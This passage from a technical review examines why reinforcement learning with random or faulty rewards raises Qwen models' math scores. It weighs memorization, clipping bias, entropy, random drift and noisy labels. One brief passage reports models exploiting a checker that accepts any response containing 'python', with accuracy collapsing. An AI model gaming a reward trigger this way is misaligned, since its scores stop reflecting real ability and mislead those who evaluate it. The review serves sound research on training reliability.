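Contamination explains why a gain might appear on old tests and not on new ones, but not why random rewards should make a model recall anything. Neither random rewards nor the single wind problem can supply the answers to 500 test problems. If the gains come from memory, the training must have changed something more general than individual answers, such as how readily the model gives an answer it has stored.

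For this missing step, the Fudan team borrowed the clipping explanation from Shao and colleagues. With a clipping limit of 0.2, the upper limit never applies to a token that starts with a probability of 0.85, because its probability would have to reach 1.02. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6. The team argued that random updates therefore tend to raise the probability of tokens that are already very probable and to cancel out for other tokens. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, the numbers in the model's answers mostly had high probabilities. On ten-step arithmetic, the probabilities were more spread out, and the team took 0.5 as typical.

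This argument has two gaps. First, a number can become highly probable because the model has worked it out in the preceding lines, as well as because the model memorized it. If clipping favors probable tokens, it should therefore favor sound calculation and code reasoning as much as recall. Second, if the right answers were already so probable, the model should have given them before training. The team argues that it failed because the answer format was improbable and had to be learned first. But clipping favors what is already probable, so it doesn't explain why an improbable format would spread.

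The chat template is another possible link. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text without Alibaba's template, but only 20.2% with it. The template evidently suppresses recall, so any training that undid its effect could bring recall back. However, the template also lowered scores on complete problems from tests that Qwen can't recite. Averaged over 16 answers per problem, scores fell from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025, from 11.4% to 8.9% on Minerva Math and from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench. Undoing the template's effect would therefore help with ordinary problem solving too, so a resulting gain on MATH-500 could come from either recall or better problem solving.

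### Looking for recall inside the model

In January 2026, a second group, Yan, Li and colleagues, tried to observe the recall directly. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards. Where they specify which reward they used, it is the incorrect-label one, so their findings are less direct evidence about random rewards.

The team sorted test questions by how training changed the result. They called questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward "leakage" samples and treated them as memorized, while those it got right both times were "stable" samples, treated as solved by reasoning. One test had 128 leakage questions from MATH-500. By using these labels, the team assumed part of what the study set out to show, because a model can also start getting a question right when it stops repeating itself, boxes its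 answer or switches to code. As a check, they repeated the partial-problem test on the leakage questions. After training, the model completed more of those from MATH-500 but showed no clear improvement on those from LiveMathBench.

They also measured perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T after a prompt X, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid X,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)^{-1/T}.$$

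A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 10 means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. During training on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. Yan and colleagues called this the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpreted it as a sign that the model was taking a shortcut from the question to a memorized answer, and that this damaged its general language ability. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

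To find where in the model the recall takes place, they examined its 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of what a model knows. The team used five methods:

- Path patching copies internal activity from one run or model into another to find out which parts cause a behavior. Copying MLP activity from the trained model into the base model recovered more of the trained model's accuracy than copying attention activity did. The recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.
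- Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The team replaced each of the three weight matrices in an MLP with uninformative values and measured the change in the model's output. For two of the matrices, the effect was largest at layers 21 and 22.
- The logit lens converts a middle layer's activity into the tokens that the model would favor if it stopped there. On a question whose answer is 4, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 strongly promoted "4".
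- A neural differential equation treats the passage through the layers as a continuous path. The paths of the leakage and stable samples diverged most strongly at layers 18 to 20.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activity. It distinguished the two groups of questions best at layer 20.

From these results, Yan and colleagues proposed a two-part memorization circuit. In this circuit, layers 18 to 20, the "Functional Anchor", trigger recall of a stored answer, and layers 21 onward, the "Structural Adapters", change the model's internal representation to use that signal. Llama and OLMo showed no comparable pattern. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern under the logit lens, but its path patching results were closer to Llama's.

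The measurements point to roughly the same layers, but they don't establish that those layers perform recall. Path patching worked about as well in earlier layers, so on its own it is evidence of a boundary at layer 21 but not of a special role for layers 18 to 20. In the logit lens example, the question asks for a + b when −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 is rewritten as a < x < b, and the model's successful response works out −1 + 5 = 4. A layer that promotes "4" could therefore be reflecting this calculation instead of recall. The questions the base model already answered correctly are probably also easier, so the probe and the diverging paths may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

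### Changing the layers

Interventions provide stronger evidence than observation. Yan and colleagues restored the original MLP weights in selected layers of the trained model. If the trained weights in those layers cause the recall, the answers that training corrected should become wrong again.

| Model | Newly right MATH-500 questions | Newly right Minerva Math questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
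| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 points of the 20-point gap between the trained and base models on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 points on Minerva Math. Accuracy on the stable questions barely changed. But the changes in these layers were not enough by themselves. When the team kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on the Minerva group, below the base model. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the shortcut but other layers store part of it. In the 1.5B model, restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy from 39.5% to 2.6%, though on only 38 questions.

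The base model's 78% in the table is surprising, because the group is supposed to contain questions it got wrong. The sorting must have depended heavily on the evaluation settings or on chance differences between samples. The base model could often answer many of these questions, so the label "leakage" is unreliable for any single question.

Yan and colleagues treated Minerva Math as contaminated, and restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered the score by more points there than on MATH-500. Yet in the Fudan team's test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the Minerva problems. The model may have memorized answers without the wording of the questions, or the layers may contribute something other than recall. One-example training had also produced a large gain on Minerva Math.

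Next, without retraining the model, the team chose ten MLP neurons in each layer that were highly active or whose output favored the right answer, and multiplied their activity by a constant. At layer 18, weakening these neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8%, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4%. The same changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

A more selective version used a probe at layer 19 to estimate whether a question would trigger recall. It weakened 50 neurons only when the estimate exceeded a threshold that few control questions reached. The probe triggered the intervention on 79 of the 128 newly right MATH-500 questions, and 19 of those answers became wrong. It didn't trigger the intervention on any of the 30 AIME 2025 or 100 LiveMathBench questions. The model therefore ran unaltered on those tests, and its unchanged scores don't show that the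 neurons are irrelevant to ordinary reasoning. The 19 lost answers are about 15% of the newly right ones. This is the study's most direct estimate of how much memory contributed to the gain, but it may be too low because the intervention only halved the neurons' activity in one layer.

### Why LiveMathBench behaves differently

Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly after spurious training, although the questions were too new for Qwen to have memorized. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggested that training had made the format of its solutions more consistent and brought out abilities it already had. They accept that spurious rewards can produce some gains without memorized answers. The same process could also contribute to the gains on MATH-500, alongside recall.

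In the control, accuracy on the newly right LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70% whichever layers the team restored, consistent with their account. But the stable questions, which should have been unaffected, were more sensitive to the changes than the newly right ones. The team attributed this to differences between the two groups. Both groups must be small, since the trained model answered only 21 of the 100 questions correctly in the neuron test.

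### Gains without memorized problems

Wu and colleagues replied to the contamination argument in August 2025. They repeated the partial-problem test on the Operation puzzles from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1-8B completed a single puzzle exactly. Training with random rewards still raised scores on these puzzles, from 27.2% to 53.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.4% to 69.2% for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. On most of the other logic tests, where both models were weak, random rewards made them worse. Wu and colleagues had linked the effects of one-example training to a model's existing ability, and they concluded that this ability also predicts the gains from random rewards better than contamination does.

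Chen and colleagues reported gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family, in a distilled Llama model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained partly trained versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards and found large gains in some runs on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards can therefore help even when the test problems have not been memorized, though memorization may still account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

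## June to December 2025: how a random reward can move a model

Memorized answers may explain which test problems a model improves on, but they don't explain how a random reward can change the model at all, since its updates should cancel out on average. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO's clipping rule keeps the updates from cancelling. Chen and colleagues disputed this in December, after repeating the experiment and often seeing gains without clipping.

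### Why the updates should cancel

Shao and colleagues noted that the effect of a random reward can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being right, because most of the penalized ones are right too. If 12 of 16 rollouts are right, a fair coin will on average reward six right answers and two wrong ones, and penalize the same number of each.

The general argument is short. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The coin ignores the responses, so every rollout has the same expected advantage. Equal numbers that add up to zero must each be zero, which gives 𝔼[A] = 0. Without clipping, each token contributes A∇w to the gradient, where w is the token's probability ratio from the GRPO objective. The advantage is independent of the response, so

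$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla w]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla w]=0.$$

Under a random reward, advantages are zero only on average. With 16 rollouts per group and a fair coin flip for each reward, the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is 0.97. This is close to the value of 1 that a correct reward gives when half the answers are right. Individual updates can therefore still move the model a long way, in directions that depend on the coin flips.

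### How clipping could favor likely tokens

Clipping discards some of these updates. With the usual limit of 0.2, positive and negative advantages both contribute while the ratio w is between 0.8 and 1.2, and they cancel on average, but only one of them contributes outside that range.

| Ratio w | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises probability | No effect | Upward |
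| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises probability | Lowers probability | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Lowers probability | Downward |

In their appendix, Shao and colleagues write this as a formula. Let μ = P(A > 0) 𝔼[A | A > 0] be the contribution of the positive advantages to the average. Since the average is zero, the negative advantages contribute −μ. The expected gradient for a token is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla J]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[g(w)],\qquad g(w)=\begin{cases}\nabla w & \text{if } w<1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le w\le 1+\varepsilon,\\ -\nabla w & \text{if } w>1+\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

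They call this the clipping bias. As described so far, it only pulls a token's probability back toward its value at the start of the step. They explain why training would favor some tokens over others by noting that the limits are proportional to the starting probability. A token that starts at 0.80 can rise to 0.96 before further increases stop counting, while one that starts at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token that starts above 0.833, the upper limit exceeds 1, so the downward pull never applies.

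The asymmetry is easier to see in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The next table shows how far a token's logit must move to reach each limit if the other logits stay the same.

| Starting probability | Lower and upper limits | Fall in logit to reach the lower limit | Rise in logit to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 and 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 and 0.012 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

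If random updates move logits up and down equally, the likely token reaches its lower clipping limit much sooner than its upper one, so the average update raises its probability. The rare token reaches its upper limit slightly sooner, so the average update lowers its probability. Clipping would then make likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer, even though the reward carries no information.

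Shao and colleagues found some evidence of this. The average probability of the tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training responses rose with clipping and stayed about the same without it. They argue that the bias affects every model but raises accuracy only if the model's most common habits are good ones, such as code reasoning in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

### Training without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards for 650 steps and removed the effect of clipping in three ways. In one run, they deleted the clipping term from the loss. In the other two, they made only one update per batch, so clipping never acted. One of these runs used all 1,024 rollouts for a single update instead of dividing them among eight updates, and the other collected only 128 rollouts per step.

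The standard run with clipping gained about 21 points on MATH-500 and used more code. None of the three runs without clipping did the same. The team then repeated each setup for 200 steps with several random seeds. Runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average.

When the team removed the clipping term, results varied widely around the average from seed to seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggested that noisy updates may accidentally reinforce useful behaviors, but left the question to future work.

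The runs with one update per batch were much steadier, but they are a weak test of clipping because they also made only an eighth as many updates. They made 650 updates in 650 steps, whereas the standard random-reward run had made 1,200 by step 150, when its score was still almost six points below its final level. The single-update runs may not have changed the model enough to affect its score much. Deleting the clipping term is a better test because it leaves the number of updates unchanged. Some runs without the term still made large gains, so clipping isn't necessary for a large gain, though it may make one more likely.

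### How often clipping acts

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with a fair-coin reward, aiming to match Shao's learning rate, group size and clipping limit. Across repeated runs, the MATH-500 score sometimes fell in runs with clipping and often improved in runs without it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, compared with a usual rate of up to about 1% in GRPO training.

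They then compared the size of the correction that clipping makes with the size of the unclipped objective. For a response of L tokens with advantage A, the two quantities are

$$N_{\text{raw}}=\sum_{t=1}^{L}w_tA,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,w_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-w_t)\,A.$$

N_raw is the response's contribution without clipping, and C is the change that the upper limit would make. Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the ratio of the average size of N_raw to that of C. With responses of 4,096 tokens, groups of 16 and clipping on 0.1% of tokens, N_raw is on average at least 17 times as large as C. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

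The bound compares the sizes of the raw term and the corrections but ignores their directions, and under a random reward the raw term has no preferred direction. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, while the total of steady pushes grows in proportion to their number. A steady push one seventeenth as large as the random ones would match their total after about 17², or 289, updates, and a 300-step run in Shao's setup makes 2,400. The theorem alone therefore can't rule out the clipping explanation. This calculation doesn't establish that explanation either, because the real ratio may be far higher than 17 and the corrections don't all point the same way.

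The training runs are stronger evidence. If clipping caused the gains, tighter limits should produce larger or more reliable gains, because they trigger clipping more often. Chen and colleagues tried limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs still failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% whatever the limit. Tighter limits mostly made the improving runs more alike. With groups of 8 rollouts instead of 16, most runs improved but their scores fluctuated more.

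Shao's random-reward run and the prompt of placeholder text had also brought the model to about 70%. Different ways of disturbing this model seem to lead to about the same accuracy. That would make sense if the model has a limited set of faults that many kinds of disturbance can easily remove.

### Entropy with and without clipping

Chen and colleagues did find one consistent effect of clipping. Under random rewards, policy entropy fell steadily in the runs with clipping and rose in the runs without it. They explain the rise with a policy that has only two options, with probabilities β and 1 − β. After one small unclipped update with a random reward, the expected change in entropy is approximately

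$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathcal{H}]\approx-c\,\eta^2\,\Phi(\beta),\qquad \Phi(\beta)=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where η is the step size and c is a positive constant that depends on the group size. Φ is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy tends to fall. It is negative when one option is more dominant than that, so entropy tends to rise.

The effect of random updates on entropy depends on how lopsided the policy already is. The updates shift the log odds, log(β/(1 − β)), up or down with equal probability. At 50:50, entropy is at its maximum of 0.693, so a shift either way lowers it. At 90:10, entropy is 0.325. A shift of 0.5 in the log odds changes the split to about 94:6, with an entropy of 0.236, or about 85:15, with an entropy of 0.431. The average of the two is 0.333, slightly more than before, because the shift toward an even split raises entropy more than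 the opposite shift lowers it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is usually lopsided in this sense. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions and estimated a version of Φ that allows for many options. It was negative for 358 questions, which fits the rise in entropy without clipping. For training with clipping, they derived an extra term that lowers entropy and outweighed the other terms at values close to those in their experiments. The derivation covers only the upper clipping limit and single-token responses, so the measured fall in entropy is better evidence than the formula.

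Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the two limits separately. Under random rewards, and with one of the two simplified update rules they studied, the change in entropy at a given point in a response is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-\mathcal{H})-p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-\mathcal{H}).$$

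p_low is the probability that the next token is one whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit. S_low is the average surprise of such tokens, where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. p_high and S_high are the same quantities for the upper limit, and the entropy 𝓗 is the average surprise over all tokens. A pretrained model usually gives most of the probability to a few tokens, so the tokens that cross a limit are mostly rare ones with above-average surprise, and both brackets are positive. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops rare tokens from becoming even less likely, and the upper limit lowers entropy because it stops them from becoming more likely.

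With both limits set at 0.2, the upper one is closer to a ratio of 1 on a logarithmic scale (0.18 away, compared with 0.22 for the lower one). This may be one reason the upper limit has the larger effect in practice. *DAPO*, a 2025 system for training language models, accordingly uses a higher upper limit to keep entropy from collapsing. Park and colleagues argue that falling entropy consistently drives the gains from random rewards and occurs in many model families.

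Chen and colleagues accept that clipping lowers entropy but reject the idea that lower entropy by itself raises accuracy. Greater confidence helps only on problems where the model already favors the right answer, as the two-option policy shows. If training raises the right answer's probability from 60% to 90%, entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 and accuracy rises by 30 points. Entropy falls by the same amount if training lowers that probability from 40% to 10%, but accuracy drops by 30 points.

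Their experiments support the same conclusion. Some unclipped runs gained accuracy while entropy rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems with clipping, entropy fell but accuracy didn't reliably improve. Wang and colleagues had also raised Qwen scores with a loss that only increased entropy, perhaps because it stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly. Lower entropy therefore can't explain the accuracy gains in general, although it may contribute in some runs.

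The entropy results also weaken the argument from the 17-fold bound. By that measure, the clipping correction is tiny compared with the raw term, yet it determines whether entropy rises or falls. A small but consistent effect can set the direction of training when the larger effect has no direction. The same could be true of accuracy, so the best evidence against the clipping explanation is still the runs that improved without clipping.

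### Counting misplaced rewards

Chen and colleagues proposed a different explanation of which models benefit. A coin toss can reward a wrong answer or fail to reward a right one, and they calculated how much these errors take away from the right answers. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are right. The signal to the right answers is the sum of their rewards after subtracting the group's mean:

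$$S=\sum_{k\ \text{right}}(r_k-\bar r).$$

With correct rewards, this sum is n(1 − n/G). The "damage" D is the difference between that ideal value and the sum that the coin produces. For a fair coin,

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(D)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

The following table applies this to groups of 16 rollouts. For example, if 12 are right, the mean correct reward is 0.75, so each right answer contributes 0.25 and the ideal signal is 12 × 0.25 = 3.

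| | 8 of 16 right | 12 of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with correct rewards | 4 | 3 |
| Expected damage from the coin toss | 4 | 3 |
| Expected signal that remains | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the signal | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Chance that rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones | 40% | 1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger model shows less damage and less variation, and that less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. This fits their observation that scores fluctuated less when a model's accuracy was near 70% than near 50%.

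This mathematical model does not adequately explain the gains. The expected damage always equals the ideal signal, so the expected remaining signal is zero for both weak and strong language models. Damage is smaller with 12 right answers out of 16 only because correct rewards would have provided less signal. The formulas are also symmetric, so a language model with 4 right answers has the same expected damage and variation as one with 12 and should, by this measure, be just as steady.

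The last row of the table does distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it doesn't produce a gain either. Chen and colleagues prove that the average damage is the same whether rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones or the reverse. The signal averages zero in both cases. The calculation can explain why a model that is usually right has steadier training curves and less to lose, but something else must raise its accuracy.

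### Stronger models and harder problems

Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards did not help Llama models. Chen and colleagues tested them on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and the score collapsed. With clipping, the model gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

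Next, the team replaced DeepScaleR with a harder set of past AIME problems. Over 20 passes through this set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose and fell with little improvement. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training on the same problems. Chen and colleagues concluded that random rewards help a model that is strong relative to its training problems, regardless of its model family. Wu, Wang and colleagues had similarly linked such gains to a model's existing ability at a task.

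The comparison between models has two weaknesses. The three-model summary averages six runs per model, but the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs had no clipping and the other two sets did. The distilled Llama model is stronger than ordinary Llama, but it also writes long chains of reasoning. The team limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which can cut off an answer before the end. Part of the distilled model's gain could therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit, and the experiments don't separate this from better reasoning.

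They also don't rule out contamination, the explanation *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposed for Qwen. Chen and colleagues call the distilled Llama model uncontaminated in one place, but elsewhere write that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

### Random drift and lucky runs

Random updates can change a model's accuracy even if they have no preferred direction. Training adds up many random changes to the weights, and their total grows as training continues. Let f(θ) be the model's expected accuracy with weights θ, and let δ be a random change with an average of zero and covariance matrix Σ. For small changes,

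$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\delta)]-f(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\nabla^2 f(\theta)\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on how accuracy curves around the starting point. Random changes raise accuracy on average if the model begins in a dip, where changes in most directions improve it, and lower accuracy if it begins near a peak. The same is true of the two-option policy, with entropy in place of accuracy. The zero-expectation argument proves that the average push on the weights is zero, but the average effect on accuracy can still be positive or negative.

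Qwen2.5-Math-7B plausibly begins in a dip, since even placeholder text in the prompt raises its score sharply. Random changes to its weights might disrupt the same unhelpful behaviors that the placeholder text does. Shao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in training, where the score fluctuates for a while, rises, and then stays high. Once the worst behaviors are gone, further random changes would help less, which would explain why so many runs level off near 70%. A model without such faults would have little to gain and could easily get worse, as the ordinary Llama models did.

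Drift may also explain why a reward probability of 0.001 worked. At that setting, almost every group contains no reward, so the average gradient is much weaker. But training programs commonly use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so weak or infrequent gradients can still move the weights substantially.

Drift alone doesn't easily explain why Shao's runs with clipping improved more consistently than those without it. Clipping might help by keeping the random steps small enough that a model can leave a bad state without damaging its other abilities. Chen and colleagues also regard clipping mainly as a stabilizer, and the collapse of the unclipped distilled Llama run shows why a stabilizer is useful. On this account, clipping affects how reliably a run succeeds, and the model's state before training determines how much it can improve. Neither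 paper directly tested this combined explanation, but it fits their results better than either clipping or misplaced rewards alone. Mao and colleagues later studied the role of the starting model by training different checkpoints on identical rollouts.

When results vary this much, picking the best ones can also create apparent gains. Suppose training with random rewards leaves scores unchanged on average, and the changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The best of six runs will then show a gain of more than 6 points on average. Choosing the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. The unclipped Llama run is an extreme case, since it had gained 11 points at step 100 but lost heavily after step 150.

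Selection is unlikely to explain Shao's main result, because the team also found gains on average over several seeds. It also doesn't explain all of Chen's results, because the comparison of three models uses averages. It matters more for claims based on a single run, including Chen's example of accuracy rising along with entropy, which the team picked from the runs that improved. That example shows that the two can rise together, but not how often they do.

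### Why the two teams may have found different results

Whether clipping appears to matter could depend on small differences in setup, such as the number of updates made on each batch of rollouts. More updates give the ratios more time to drift away from 1, so clipping acts more often. Shao's standard runs made eight updates per batch. Chen and colleagues list a batch size of 128 without specifying what it counts. If it means 128 prompts, their runs may have made a different number of updates per batch. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Chen's runs, but it may have been more common in Shao's.

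The teams may also have used different prompts. Chen and colleagues included an instruction to box the final answer, and write that Shao's prompt left it out. But Shao's paper lists that instruction in the default Qwen prompt that the team used. The prompt matters because it affects how many faults the model has at the start, and a model that already boxes its answers has less to gain from random changes. The teams also used different training software, which can change details such as how the loss is averaged over tokens.

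The earlier experiment by Oertell and colleagues, in which one random-reward run improved and another got worse, differed much more. Chen and colleagues point out that it used different training problems, a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, a smaller batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a fifth of Shao's. The distance a random walk covers is proportional to the step size and to the square root of the number of steps, so with steps a fifth as large, it would need about 25 times as many to go equally far. If drift causes the gains, the model in that experiment may have stayed too close to its starting point to show them reliably.

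Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision, two months after Chen's paper appeared. To settle the disagreement, one team would have to run both setups in the same software, with the same number of updates per batch and enough seeds to compare the full range of outcomes. The team would also have to record how often clipping takes effect in each run and stop every run at a step chosen in advance.

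## 2025 to 2026: partly wrong labels, majority votes and confidence as rewards

Researchers also tested rewards that carry more information about the right answer than a coin toss, which carries none, but less than a correct answer key. These rewards came from answer keys with errors, the model's own majority vote, and the model's confidence. Comparing them helps show which improvements come from the information in the reward and which ones almost any training would produce in a Qwen model.

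### Changing the key to one problem

In the one-example study, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the wind problem with four different answer keys. They kept the rest of the loss the same, including the entropy term that encourages varied output. Before this training, the model scored 36.0% on MATH-500 and 6.7% on AIME 2024.

| Answer key | Model learns to match it | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
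|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original, slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | Yes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| A very large number that the model never gives | No | 64.4% | 9.6% |

No rollout ever matches the large number used as the key, so the reward provides no signal. Only the other parts of the loss can change the model, and they had already brought it to 65.4% without any reward.

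The answer keys 12.7 and 12.8 work equally well because solutions ending in either number usually differ only in the last step, so both keys reinforce nearly the same reasoning.

With 4 as the key, a rollout that solves the problem correctly gets a negative advantage, and one that reaches 4 by mistake gets a positive one. The model learned to give 4 reliably and scored about seven points lower on MATH-500 than when it was trained with a key it could never match and so earned no reward. The score was still 21 points above the untrained model's, probably because the model had to finish its answer in a readable form to earn the reward.

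The order of the two lowest scores is less certain than it looks, because each figure is the best score of a single run. The 64.4% was probably a brief peak, since training on entropy without a reward soon ruins a model.

### Wrong labels in a larger training set

Wang and colleagues also put random errors into the answer key for their full pool of 1,209 problems. They added or subtracted numbers up to 10, sometimes changed the sign, and altered the numerators and denominators of fractions in the same way.

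| Training set | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool, correct labels | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| Full pool, 60% wrong | 71.8% | 34.6% |
| Full pool, 90% wrong | 67.8% | 31.2% |
| Wind problem only | 72.8% | 35.0% |

With 90% wrong labels, the model kept 85% of its MATH-500 gain, largely because most of that gain does not depend on correct labels. A format reward on the same pool had produced 65.0%, and correct labels added 8.6 points to that. About four fifths of those points remained when 60% of the labels were wrong, and about a third when 90% were.

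The kind of error also matters. A randomly altered answer key is usually a number the model never gives, like the very large number in the wind experiment, so the problem has little effect on training and doesn't teach the model any particular mistake. When 90% of the keys are wrong, about 120 problems still have correct ones, which should be plenty if training on one problem is enough.

Yet this run did worse than training on the wind problem alone, by 3.8 points on average with GRPO and 0.9 with PPO. Some of the altered keys may have matched the model's own mistakes, such as answers off by one. The useful signal was also weaker, because only about 13 of the 128 problems in each batch had a correct key, while the entropy term acted on all 128.

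### Random errors and learnable errors

The October 2026 survey *Checking the Checkers* reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than how often they occur. It describes a faulty checker by two error rates. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the checker rewards a wrong response and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. If r* is the correct reward and r̃ the one the checker gives, then

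$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^{+}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a fair coin. If a checker is wrong more often than a coin, J is negative and training pushes the model away from right answers. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal but does not change its sign.

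For the pool with altered keys, nearly all the errors are rejected right answers, so J is about 0.4 with 60% wrong labels and 0.1 with 90%. Both values are positive, which predicts slower learning in the right direction. Studies in the survey broadly support this prediction:

- Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J = 0, it learned nothing.
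- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the questions had inverted rewards, although J was still 0.4.
- Plesner and colleagues found that inverting the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups cost less than 2 points of validation reward on coding tasks. Inverting 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
- El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent random errors, depending on the model. Their setup had no clipping, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

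A low starting score makes the Qwen result with 40% inverted rewards look more impressive than it is. The model started at 4.8% in that study but scored 41.6% before training in the tests by Shao and colleagues, so much of the gain must have come from fixing how it answered.

J also does not explain the wind experiment. If 12.7 is the right answer, a key of 12.8 rejects every right response and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative, as it is with a key of 4. Yet 12.8 gave the best MATH-500 score of the four keys. The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the final answer is right, and it does not account for whether the accepted wrong answers come from sound reasoning.

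Errors that match a model's own mistakes are more harmful than random ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with wrong answers the model itself had given. The average score over five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. The trained model also solved fewer problems than the base model when both had several attempts at each. Correcting the gradient for a known error rate did not help, and the only remedy that worked was rechecking the labels.

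This is compatible with the gains that Shao and colleagues reported from incorrect labels, which were 5 points smaller on MATH-500 than the gain from correct ones. A Qwen model trained on incorrect labels can score well above its starting point and still do worse than one trained on correct labels.

The worst cases involve errors that a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The effect of such an error depends on what the model does once it has found the trigger. A reward for the same word had raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models, because they already wrote code that tended to lead to right answers.

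This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

### Voting instead of an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test problems themselves without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those responses, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label. The labels come from a new majority vote each time, so they change as the model does.

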